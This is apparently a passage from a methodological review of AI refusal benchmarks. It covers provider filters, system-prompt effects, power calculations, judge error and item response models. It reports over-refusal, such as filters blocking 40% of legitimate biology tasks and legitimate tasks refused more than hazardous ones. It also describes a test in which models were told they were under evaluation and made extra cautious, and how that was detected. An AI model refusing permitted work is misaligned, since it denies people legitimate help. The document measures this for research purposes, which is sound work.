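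Nine of the 18 models in this analysis refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and hedged on at least a tenth of them. Amazon Nova Pro, which also refused very little, fully answered 96%. Whether hedging makes an answer safer depends on what the model leaves out, which Weidener and colleagues have not yet analyzed. A hedged answer could be a complete protocol with a disclaimer, or it could just point to harmless material. Judges found a safety-related reason in only about a third of the nine models' hedged answers, and much of the hedging may therefore have nothing to do with caution.

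### Is the provider effect a filter effect?

Four of the five models with the highest refusal rates came from Anthropic. After adjusting for task and risk class, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval runs from 15 to 30 if the analysis groups answers by prompt, and from 6 to 78 if it groups them by model. The wider interval is more appropriate because the comparison includes only four Anthropic models.

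Weidener and colleagues attribute the effect to Anthropic's access path, meaning the model and any filters around it. Their main reason is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carry the same code, "safety policy", which suggests a few standard refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning.

The code is weak evidence for this. The scoring rules assign it to answers that a filter blocked, without input from the judges, so the code is uniform partly because of the rules. It was also the most common code among the other providers' refusals.

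Other results in the same paper support the conclusion better. Every Anthropic refusal on the 15 controls was a filter block, as were the great majority in a follow-up test. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also disagreed on only 6 of 703 paired answers. Two models deciding separately would probably differ more often, since each answer involves some randomness. A filter therefore probably accounts for most of Anthropic's refusals, and counting the blocked answers in the main test would show how many.

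Like Anthropic, xAI uses an input filter. According to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it refuses almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. Part of Grok's high J may come from this filter.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) recorded filter blocks and models' own refusals separately. It gave AI agents 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard, using several of the models in RefusalBench. All four providers had filters, and in most set-ups the filters caused more refusals than the models did. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. The 4% may understate the model's caution, since it can't decline a request that the filter has already stopped.

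Nearly every set-up refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which would give a negative J. The legitimate tasks contained more alarming words, while the hazards were in attached data. A system that does well on tasks with explicitly stated dangers can therefore still fail on tasks like these.

The share of refusals that come from a filter rather than the model can also change with a new release. LatchBio, where several of the benchmark's authors work, later found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model.

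### Whose values does a filter express?

When a filter causes a gap in refusal rates, the gap can reflect a value judgement by the company, but it is not a difference between the models' values. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, accepting many false alarms to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filters, which are smaller AI systems, and cut the biology requests they diverted by about 85%. Because this drop came from updating separate software, treating the earlier blocks as evidence of Fable 5's values would wrongly imply that the update changed those values.

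A filter can intervene without producing a refusal. When Fable 5's filter intervenes, Opus 5, a less capable model, receives the request instead. A study that recorded only the final text could attribute Opus 5's answer to Fable 5.

Researchers can often tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a provider's filter. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a filter block carries a special marker, while a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. To learn how the model would have responded to a blocked request, researchers need access to it without the filter. Anthropic grants this to some users after vetting them, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without its provider's filter. To isolate the filter's effect, the rest of the set-up has to stay the same. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared Kimi K3 with and without a provider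 filter but also switched off its extended reasoning, so a gap between the two versions could come from either change.

### Does the system prompt explain the gap?

Weidener and colleagues repeated 36 of their prompts on five models with four other system set-ups. One had no system prompt. The other three gave the model the role of a responsible researcher, an assurance that the user was a qualified scientist, or an instruction to refuse when in doubt.

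| Model | No system prompt | Researcher role | Vouches for user | Refuse when in doubt | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 5.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.7 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 35.6 points |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 86.7 points |

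The neutral wording of the original system prompt therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic's models refused so much more than these three. But the instruction to refuse when in doubt raised Nova Pro's refusal rate above Sonnet's.

Weidener and colleagues interpret the narrow ranges for the Claude models as a sign of a filter. Part of this stability is a ceiling effect. Both models refused every borderline and dual-use request in every version, so their refusal rates could vary only on the harmless third of the prompts. On those prompts, Sonnet's refusal rate ranged from 42% to 62%. It was highest when the system prompt vouched for the user, although that wording was meant to reduce refusals. With an instruction to refuse when in doubt, the rate was 42%, the same as with no system prompt. A filter that blocks a fixed set of requests could produce this result, but so could a model that classified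 the remaining requests as clearly acceptable.

The figures for the other three models are less certain. One of the three replacement judges labeled 58% of the answers it reviewed "unusable", including long, substantive ones. The table doesn't count answers with that final label as refusals. Counting them would raise DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without a system prompt from 15% to 93%.

### A snapshot from May 2026

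RefusalBench's results apply to the systems providers offered in May 2026. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and xAI has released Grok 4.6.

A model's refusals can also change while its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes tests of 52 models on 542 biology prompts. Within three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the hazardous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google had introduced blocks outside the model, while its answers to the harmless prompts were unaffected. Over the same period, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 Pro began refusing fewer of the hazardous prompts. A comparison of refusals therefore needs to state when each test was run and how the model was accessed, as well as the model's name.

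## How many prompts and repeated answers does a comparison of a few models need?

If researchers compare two to ten named models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 as offered in May 2026, and make no claim about any others, the choice of models adds no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, the randomness of the answers and the judge.

### Telling 30% from 20%

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Suppose model A would refuse 30% of all the prompts that a study might have used, and model B 20%. If each model answers its own random set of prompts once, the number of prompts per model is

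n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives 80% power, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no answer. Telling a 30% refusal rate from a 20% one takes 7.85 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290 prompts per model. Smaller gaps need far more prompts, such as about 1,090 per model to tell 25% from 20%.

These prompts have to be independent, so five paraphrases of one request don't count as five prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of such overlap on MGSM, treating it as 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages. Accounting for the similarity between versions of the same problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions were worth only about 700 independent ones.

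### Giving every model the same prompts

Most studies give all models the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise because some prompts are harder to refuse than others for every model. If d is the share of prompts that exactly one of the two models refuses, and δ is the gap between their refusal rates, the number needed is

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ².

If the two models' refusals were unrelated, they would differ on 38% of the prompts, with one model refusing and the other not, and the comparison would again need about 290 prompts. If their refusals correlate at 0.5, they differ on about 20% of the prompts, and 147 prompts are enough.

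The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but it fits a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). On many tests with right and wrong answers, the variance of the difference between two models was close to p(1 − p), about half of what it would be if each model answered a separate set of questions. At a refusal rate of 25%, that rule also gives 147 prompts. Wang did not study refusals, so a pilot should check the correlation.

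Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. However, the example uses a variance of 1/9 where Miller's own formula gives 1/12. With the correct variance, about 727 questions would be enough.

Ten models form 45 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would produce false alarms. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for every pair tested, including those that a researcher might not report. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 45, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.26 and the number of prompts needed from 147 to about 314. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of whether any of the models differ, which reduces to the paired test when there are only two.

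### Comparing target gaps takes about four times the answers

A model-by-target difference, (A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂), combines four refusal rates, each with its own sampling error, while a gap between two models combines two. Its variance is therefore about twice as large, so each cell (one model with one target) needs about twice as many prompts for the same precision. With four cells instead of two, the total number of answers is about four times as large.

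Suppose model A refuses 30% of requests about target 1 and 20% about target 2, while model B refuses 20% for both. A's gap between targets is then 10 points larger than B's. Detecting that difference takes about 540 prompts for each combination of model and target, or 2,170 answers in total, if each combination uses separate prompts. Detecting only A's gap between 30% and 20% takes about 290 prompts per target, or 580 answers. Comparing the two models' gaps therefore takes slightly less than twice as many prompts per combination and slightly less than four times as many answers, because answers vary less at a 20% refusal rate than at 30%.

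That rule applies to effects of equal size. If the difference between the models' target gaps is only half as large as the gap between their overall rates, detecting it takes about 16 times as many answers. But about 25 prompts per cell would be enough to detect a difference as large as the 39 points that Liu and colleagues found between Chinese and American models.

### Why repeated answers don't replace prompts

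Collecting ten answers to each of 100 prompts gives 1,000 answers, but a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. The design effect measures how much information this repetition wastes:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ.

Suppose a model gives K = 10 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is ρ = 0.8. The design effect is then 8.2, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 122 answers to different prompts. Collecting more answers per prompt could not raise that number above 125. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would make the standard error almost three times too small.

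The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but a plausible one. A model that refuses 20% of the time would have this correlation if it chose at random on about 13% of prompts and was perfectly consistent on the rest. That 13% is near the low end of the flip rates Larsen found at temperature 1. Repeating prompts helps more when models are less consistent. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, which makes the correlation one third. The same 1,000 answers would then be worth 250 independent ones.

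*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same budget on new questions first.

Repeated answers are more useful when the models share prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes the variation in difficulty that affects them all alike, but leaves the randomness in each model's answers, which then makes up more of the remaining error. Wang found that in these paired comparisons, the error from this randomness was usually larger than the error from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from random answers.

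Refusals are probably more consistent than solutions to mathematics problems, so the gain from repeating prompts should be smaller. With the correlations assumed here, collecting ten answers per prompt from each model instead of one lowers the number of shared prompts needed from 147 to 95, but raises the total number of answers from 294 to 1,900. Repeating prompts can be worthwhile when they are expensive to produce. If writing and checking a prompt costs 20 times as much as getting one answer from each model, the cheapest design collects three or four answers per prompt from each model.

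Repeated answers are what a study needs when its prompts aren't a sample from anything larger. For example, a company may care only about 50 requests that its staff send every day. The same applies to a single prompt, where showing that A refuses 60% of the time and B 40% takes about 94 answers from each model. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment, because relying on one answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts. This advice is for finding out how a model usually responds to a particular prompt, not for deciding how many answers are needed to compare two averages.

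Repeated answers also make a common trait easier to see. In the MultiJail simulation, the trait's share of the variance rose from 24% with one answer per prompt to 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. Averaging away random noise would produce roughly this pattern. If all the other variance with one answer were noise, the trait's share would rise to 76% with ten answers and 90% with thirty. Zhang and colleagues settled on ten answers per prompt to limit the cost.

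This is consistent with the design effect of 8.2. Analyzing how models' answers correlate removes each prompt's average difficulty, as a paired comparison does, so random variation between repeated answers makes up more of the remaining variance. Thirty answers per prompt can show the structure of refusals on the 315 prompts more clearly, but they give no information about prompts that MultiJail left out.

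Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for sampling repeated answers. Miller warns that it changes the model's behavior and can turn random variation in the answers to each question into larger differences between questions. For instance, a model that refuses a prompt 30% of the time at temperature 1 might never refuse it at temperature 0.

Researchers should also check that their repeated answers are newly generated. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of judges, found that the software relaying the requests had initially returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

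### Adding judges to the calculation

The calculations so far assume correct labels. If several judges label every answer, the variance of the gap between two models is

Var(gap) = 2 × [σ²_MP/P + σ²_A/(PK) + σ²_MJ/J + σ²_MPJ/(PJ) + σ²_E/(PKJ)],

where P is the number of prompts, K the number of answers per prompt and J the number of judges. This adapts Anand's formula, which has repeated scores of one answer, by adding a term for repeated answers from the model.

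| Term | Source of error |
|---|---|
| σ²_MP | A model refuses particular prompts more or less than its overall rate and the prompt's difficulty would predict |
| σ²_A | The model's answers to the same prompt vary at random |
| σ²_MJ | A judge labels one model's answers more strictly than another's |
| σ²_MPJ | A judge does so only on particular prompts |
| σ²_E | A judge makes random errors on single answers |

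A judge who is equally strict with both models doesn't affect the gap, so the formula has no term for general strictness. The number of prompts divides every term except σ²_MJ. If a judge mistakes one model's style of hedging for refusal, adding prompts makes the estimated gap more precise but doesn't correct that error.

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, can be used to choose P, K and J. Researchers first run a pilot, called a G study, to estimate the size of each source of error. Then, in a D study, they put those estimates into the formula to calculate the error for different designs. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, recommends the method for seeing which errors matter and for designing efficient measurements.

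*Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (National Council on Measurement in Education, NCME, 2025) gives a small example with three tasks and two raters. Real differences between people account for 0.25 of the variance, and errors that affect their ranking account for 0.09, so the reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.74. Of the 0.09, 0.05 comes from tasks, 0.02 from raters and 0.02 from their combination. Doubling the number of tasks would therefore raise the reliability to about 0.82, and doubling the number of raters to about 0.78.

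NCME also gives a lower figure, 0.68, for judging people against a fixed standard rather than against each other, because differences in the tasks' difficulty and the raters' strictness no longer cancel out. Similarly, showing that a model refuses at least 95% of dangerous requests takes more evidence than showing that it refuses more of them than another model does.

Messing applied this method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges to rate four models' answers to 36 prompts. Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the error in the overall safety rate, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges with three versions of their instructions, instead of one judge with one version, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design, with eight repeats, cut it by only another 5%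 at 120 times the cost.

Ignoring these sources made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in Messing's safety and political examples. Larger samples can make the problem worse. Chatbot Arena collects people's votes for the better of two answers. With 2,000 comparisons from its data, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge contained the average over all the judges and instructions only 78% of the time. They contained that average much more often with 100 comparisons, because the intervals were wider.

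The 43.8% can't be applied to a gap between models, because a judge's average strictness cancels out. Any difference in how the judge treats the two models remains, and Messing's method does not estimate it.

Anand estimated the smallest difference between systems that judges scoring answers from 0 to 5 could establish as significant. The study covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) and nine judges. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, that difference was 0.63 points for one judge with 30 questions and 0.54 with all 80. The published variances imply that even unlimited questions would lower it only to about 0.47. These thresholds are optimistic, because a true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time. To reach significance 80% of the time, it would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

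This limit depends on the judges and their task. Anand's nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one, and with that panel the reliability of a single judge on MT-Bench could never exceed 0.60. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.80. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.99, although the answer shown first had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points. Labeling refusals is a different task, so none of these figures applies directly to it.

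Larsen's two judges, who disagreed by about 6 points on the gap between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, give a rough idea for refusals. If we treat them as random draws from the judges that a researcher might have used, the choice of judge gives the gap a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Adding this to the paired comparison of 30% with 20% changes the number of prompts considerably:

| Judges | Shared prompts needed |
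|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 2 | About 500 |
| 3 | About 280 |
| No such error | 147 |

An estimate from two judges and two models is very uncertain, and these judges may disagree more than most. But the table shows that a few points of disagreement between judges can matter more than hundreds of prompts.

Additional judges help most if they make different mistakes. Anand found that open-weight judges from different families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how they used the scale. The same model accessed through two providers gave nearly the same judgments. If all the judges misread a model's hedging in the same way, averaging their scores won't remove the error, and people have to check a sample of each model's answers.

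Having one judge label the same answers again doesn't measure this error either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a judge that always repeats its labels gets a perfect reliability of 1.000. The paper instead varies the wording of the judge's instructions, because different studies will word them differently. With only three wordings, the estimate is imprecise.

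### Three worked designs

The table gives the numbers for detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. It rests on these assumptions:

- The prompts or templates are independent random draws from the requests that the study is about.
- A model's answers to the same prompt correlate at 0.8.
- Single answers correlate at 0.5 between two models given the same prompt, and between two targets in the same template.
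- One model's target gap on a template is unrelated to the other model's gap on that template.
- The judge adds no error that differs between models or targets.
- The researchers planned one comparison in advance and measure it in percentage points.

| Comparison | True refusal rates | 1 answer per cell | 3 answers per cell | 10 answers per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two models, same prompts | A 30%, B 20% | 147 prompts, 294 answers | 108 prompts, 648 answers | 95 prompts, 1,900 answers |
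| Gap between two targets in one model, same templates | Target 1 30%, target 2 20% | 147 templates, 294 answers | 108 templates, 648 answers | 95 templates, 1,900 answers |
| Model-by-target gap, same templates | A 30% and 20%, B 20% and 20% | 273 templates, 1,092 answers | 200 templates, 2,400 answers | 175 templates, 7,000 answers |

The first two rows match because they use the same rates and correlations. In practice, fewer templates may be enough for the second row if two versions of a template that differ only in the target get more similar answers than two models give. The third row also needs fewer templates if the models' target gaps are positively correlated across templates. With a correlation of 0.5, 191 templates with one answer per cell would be enough, instead of 273.

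Many existing sets of prompts are smaller than this. RefusalBench has 47 harmless prompts with five answers each, enough to detect a gap of about 15 points between two models under the same assumptions. A study with 40 templates and ten answers per cell could reliably detect a model-by-target difference of about 21 points, but it would detect a true difference of 15 points only about half the time.

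## How many models do these analyses need?

A comparison of two named models needs only those two models, because its sampling error comes from the prompts and answers. Item response models and tests for differential item functioning (DIF) need many models, because they estimate each prompt's properties from the models that answered it. Roughly 100 independent models are enough to estimate a prompt's difficulty, and about 500 are enough to estimate its discrimination well. Detecting large DIF on a single prompt takes at least 150 models per developer. The largest refusal study has 192 models, many of them closely related.

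### What human testing recommends

Adding prompts to a benchmark doesn't make up for having few models, because each prompt has its own difficulty and discrimination to estimate. The HarmBench table that Stewart and colleagues analyzed has 32,238 answers, but only 81 for each prompt. Their simplest two-parameter fit estimated 877 numbers from those answers, one for each model and two for each prompt.

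Under the Rasch formula, the standard error of a prompt's difficulty is about

SE(b) ≈ 1/√(N × P(1 − P)),

where N is the number of models and P is their chance of refusing. With 100 models and a P of 50%, the standard error is 0.2. Linacre (1994), in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, recommends about 30 people for estimating a difficulty to within one unit and about 100 for half a unit, both with 95% confidence. Half a unit is the difference between refusing a prompt 50% and 62% of the time. One-sided prompts need more respondents. If the models refuse a prompt 95% of the time, the same precision takes about five times as many.

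Discrimination is harder to estimate because it is the steepness of a curve, and models whose strictness is close to the prompt's difficulty provide little information about steepness. *Recovery of Two- and Three-Parameter Logistic Item Characteristic Curves* (Hulin, Lissak and Drasgow, 1982) found in simulations that 500 people and 30 items were adequate for some uses of the two-parameter formula. For example, a prompt might have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, and the models' strictness might follow a standard normal distribution. Even if researchers knew each model's strictness exactly, the 95% interval for the discrimination would run from about 0.8 to 2.2 with 81 models and from 1.2 to 1.8 with 500.

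According to Zwick's review, Educational Testing Service (ETS) requires at least 200 people in the smaller group and 500 in total for DIF analyses when assembling a test. The minimums are there to ensure enough statistical power. If both groups refuse a prompt about half the time, groups of 200 and 300 give an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of about 1.7, which is below the 1.9 at which ETS starts to class DIF as large. With 21 and 11 models, as in the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic on HarmBench, the odds ratio would have to be about 8 for the same chance of detection.

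Differences are even harder to detect on real HarmBench prompts, because both developers' models passed most of them. On average, a prompt drew about one unsafe answer from Anthropic's 11 models and three from OpenAI's 21. Almost no prompts were strongly flagged after matching by request type, but this is therefore weak evidence that the two developers' models treat individual prompts alike. Zwick suggests that ETS could probably relax its minimum sample sizes if it used better flagging rules, but better rules would hardly justify a group of only 11 models.

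Tests of measurement invariance have no comparable minimum. In *Power and Precision in Confirmatory Factor Analytic Tests of Measurement Invariance*, Meade and Bauer (2007) found that no single ratio of people to items guaranteed enough power. Power also depends on how many items measure each trait and how closely those items track the trait. These tests estimate the items' properties separately in each group, so the size of each group matters, not just the total. Every model can answer in every language, so a comparison of languages can use all the models in each group, while a comparison of developers has to divide them.

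| Analysis | Guideline from human testing | Refusal studies |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch difficulty | 30 people for ±1 unit, 100 for ±0.5 | 81 models on HarmBench |
| Two-parameter formula | About 500 people | Up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, 61 configurations on MultiJail |
| DIF | 200 people in the smaller group, 500 in total | 11 models in the smaller group, 32 in total |
| Invariance | No fixed number | 61 configurations in each of ten languages |

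### What goes wrong with few models

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether the usual fitting methods work on data shaped like AI benchmark results, which have few models, many items and abilities that may be skewed or clustered. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three item response formulas in 18,000 conditions. Because they set the true values, they could check how well each method recovered them.

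The study compared four methods. Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item properties that make the observed answers most probable. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values, and variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a faster approximation. The fourth method trains a neural network to estimate the values. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the methods that scale could give unreliable model rankings and item properties when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

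Refusal studies have had both kinds of problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal maximum likelihood, and most of their fits without extra assumptions stopped at the program's step limit. Adding a fourth parameter per prompt worsened the fit to some benchmarks, which is impossible if the program has found the best solution. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, and their one-dimensional two-parameter model predicted worse than the simpler Rasch model.

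When models cluster, a prompt's difficulty is hard to estimate if it falls in a gap between the clusters. Suppose 40 models have a strictness near 2 and 40 near −2, and all the strict models refuse a prompt while all the lenient ones comply. Any difficulty well inside the gap fits these answers almost perfectly, and the fit keeps improving as the discrimination increases. Refusal data can look somewhat like this. In the MultiJail study by Zhang and colleagues, the Grok configurations without extended reasoning had an average strictness of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the whole pool.

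Computing power does not always limit these analyses. Dhar and colleagues used about 280 hours of GPU time to collect the answers, then fitted 159 item response models in under one hour of processor time.

### What priors can and cannot repair

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable discrimination is by randomly splitting their models into two halves and fitting the formula to each. They picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of it remained in the other. Without extra assumptions, these prompts kept an average of 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench over ten splits. Each half had at most 96 models, so a study the size of the HarmBench audit should get roughly similar results.

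The drop is large because picking the highest estimates also picks the ones most inflated by chance. Among hundreds of prompts, a few will happen to divide a small set of models almost perfectly, and the program gives them enormous discrimination estimates that don't recur with the next set of models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added two priors, which are assumptions about which values are plausible before seeing the data. One makes extreme discriminations unlikely, and the other applies to the prompts' baseline refusal rates. With these priors, the top 25 prompts kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

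Part of that improvement comes from lower estimates in the first half, which have less room to fall. A prior so strong that it gave every prompt the same discrimination would achieve 100%, but it wouldn't show which prompts discriminate best. The priors here were much weaker and left most estimates unchanged. They mainly stop a few prompts from dominating a short test or a strictness score.

Researchers can also estimate the prior from the data. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) does this for hundreds of exam questions across dozens of classes, using the overall pattern among questions to stabilize the estimate for each one. This approach would suit refusal benchmarks too, but in a DIF analysis, a prior centered on zero pulls real gaps toward zero along with false ones when there is little data on a prompt. A prior also can't make up for kinds of models that are missing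 from the pool.

### How many of the models are independent?

Models from one developer share training data and methods, so they may share an odd reaction to a prompt. The pool in the eight-benchmark study covers 36 developers, but Alibaba has 36 of the 192 models and Mistral AI has 19. If each developer's models all reacted identically, the pool would be equivalent to about 13 equally represented developers. This figure is the square of the total number of models divided by the sum of the squared number from each developer. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) uses the same calculation to show that 16 sources of data on AI progress are equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources, because one of them supplies most of the results.

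The effective number of independent models is somewhere between 13 and 192. The design effect used for repeated answers also works for related models. A model in this pool belongs, on average, to a developer with 14.7 models. If two models from the same developer correlate at 0.1 in how they react to a prompt, after allowing for strictness, the design effect is 1 + 13.7 × 0.1 ≈ 2.4, and the 192 models provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. The 0.1 is only an illustration, as none of these studies has measured this correlation for refusals.

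Counting developers also misses some relationships between models. The pool includes versions of Meta's Llama released by NVIDIA, Nous Research and DeepSeek. It also includes two catalog entries that probably run the same model. Their answers differed on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, slightly less than either entry's own answers differed when it was asked again.

The dependence among MultiJail's 61 configurations is easier to judge, because they come from 16 base models and changing a model's randomness setting hardly changes its strictness. For estimating prompt properties, they probably provide little more information than 16 models would, and those 16 come from only five families.

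But related models are not always interchangeable. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two variants of the same Mistral model that differed by only 17 correct answers out of 5,761. On one task, the first variant did about 30 percentage points better when the right option was A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model answers particular items while barely changing its total score.

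Dependence also affects checks that split the pool. When the split is random, closely related models can end up in different halves, so the 68% and 76% may be somewhat too high. Zheng and Yang avoid this by keeping each publisher's models in the same half.

A comparison of developers is meant to detect reactions that all of one developer's models share. But when the group includes near-copies, such as the dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, quirks that only those copies share can be mistaken for a pattern across OpenAI's models.

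### What different respondents can show

| Respondents | What differs between them | What their answers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different developers | Training data, methods and policies | How a prompt works across models in general |
| Releases from one developer | Size, date and later training | Whether a reaction persists across that developer's models |
| Checkpoints (copies of one model saved during training) | Amount of training | When a reaction appears |
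| One model at several settings | Randomness or system prompt | Whether a reaction depends on the set-up |
| Repeated answers from one model | Chance | How often this model refuses the prompt |

Each of these is a legitimate respondent for some question, but it is a mistake to analyze one kind and draw conclusions about another. For example, entering 16 models at four settings each as 64 respondents roughly halves the standard errors the program reports, although the study still includes only 16 models.

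Simulated respondents are not yet a good substitute for real ones. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to have language models imitate students solving programming problems. The abilities estimated from the best imitation correlated at only about 0.36 with those of the real students. None of these sources describes an attempt to simulate the refusals of AI models that don't exist yet.

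### Reusing earlier estimates of the prompts

A team studying one new model doesn't need a large pool of models if an earlier study has estimated the prompts' difficulty and discrimination. The team can hold those values fixed and estimate only the new model's strictness. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of prompts.

Researchers can also use fixed values to check a single model for an unusual pattern of refusals. A person-fit statistic compares the model's responses with those expected from its strictness. A model gets a poor score if it complies with requests that nearly all models refuse and refuses requests that nearly all models comply with, even if its overall refusal rate is ordinary.

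Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 direct HarmBench requests. A system prompt told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every request, in others only to the kind of harm where the model was weakest, and in others only to requests with a trigger phrase. At a cutoff that flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught 90% of the runs limited to one kind of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs where the model was cautious throughout, because a shift on every prompt looks like greater strictness. Comparing the model's strictness with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout.

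For refusals, this is a promising way to find a model that is unusually strict on one subject, though it can't show why. It also depends on the earlier pool of models. A calibration from 2024 models may fit a 2026 model badly, and one made in English can't be assumed to hold in Swahili. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also points out that item response models can't predict results on prompts that nobody has calibrated.

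Linking an old calibration to a new one requires shared models or shared prompts. Costa examined seven AI systems that the evaluator METR had measured on two versions of its test of how long a task AI can complete. Differences between systems were about 21% larger on the new version (95% interval 2% to 39%). Costa estimates that detecting a 10% increase would take about 23 to 31 shared systems, if their results were as noisy and spread out as those in the two small comparisons behind the estimate.

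Researchers may eventually be able to predict a prompt's difficulty from its text and skip the calibration. Truong and colleagues report that predicted difficulties of school reading questions correlated at 0.77 with measured ones, but they consider the method workable only in restricted areas. They leave safety evaluation out of their roadmap because the right response depends on context and values.

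### Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers

A yes-or-no answer hides whether the model was nearly certain or close to even. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use the probability itself where it is available. In multiple-choice tests, software can often read off the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. If that probability is q and the two-parameter formula predicts P, the answer adds

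q × ln(P) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − P)

to the measure of fit. For a yes-or-no answer, q is 1 or 0, so the same formula covers both kinds of data.

In their simulations with 100 items, the standard errors of item properties fell with the square root of the number of models, whether the models gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities. The errors were smaller with probabilities from the start. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with yes-or-no answers reduced the errors slightly more than adding another 100 with yes-or-no answers. But adding a few models with yes-or-no answers to a pool with probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gives the noisier yes-or-no answers the same weight as the more precise probabilities.

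The gain would probably be smaller for refusals. In the simulations, models depart from the formula only through random noise, and Takayama and Shimizu chose how noisy the probabilities would be. Real models also depart from it in stable ways, which more precise probabilities don't remove. If models' repeated answers to the same prompt correlate at 0.8 across the pool, random noise makes up a fifth of the variance. In that case, 81 models with exactly known chances of refusing would estimate the prompt's average refusal rate about as precisely as 101 models with one answer each.

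In practice, probabilities can also predict held-out answers less accurately than yes-or-no scoring does. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found this in a study of cultural knowledge. The likely reason is that the probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated.

Refusals are also harder to measure because models usually write them as sentences, so no single answer option gives the probability of a refusal. Forcing the model to choose "refuse" or "comply" would change the task, and changing the answer format alone shifted refusal rates by tens of percentage points in some models. The share of refusals among repeated answers is a closer substitute for that probability, but Takayama and Shimizu stress that repeated queries reduce noise without adding respondents.

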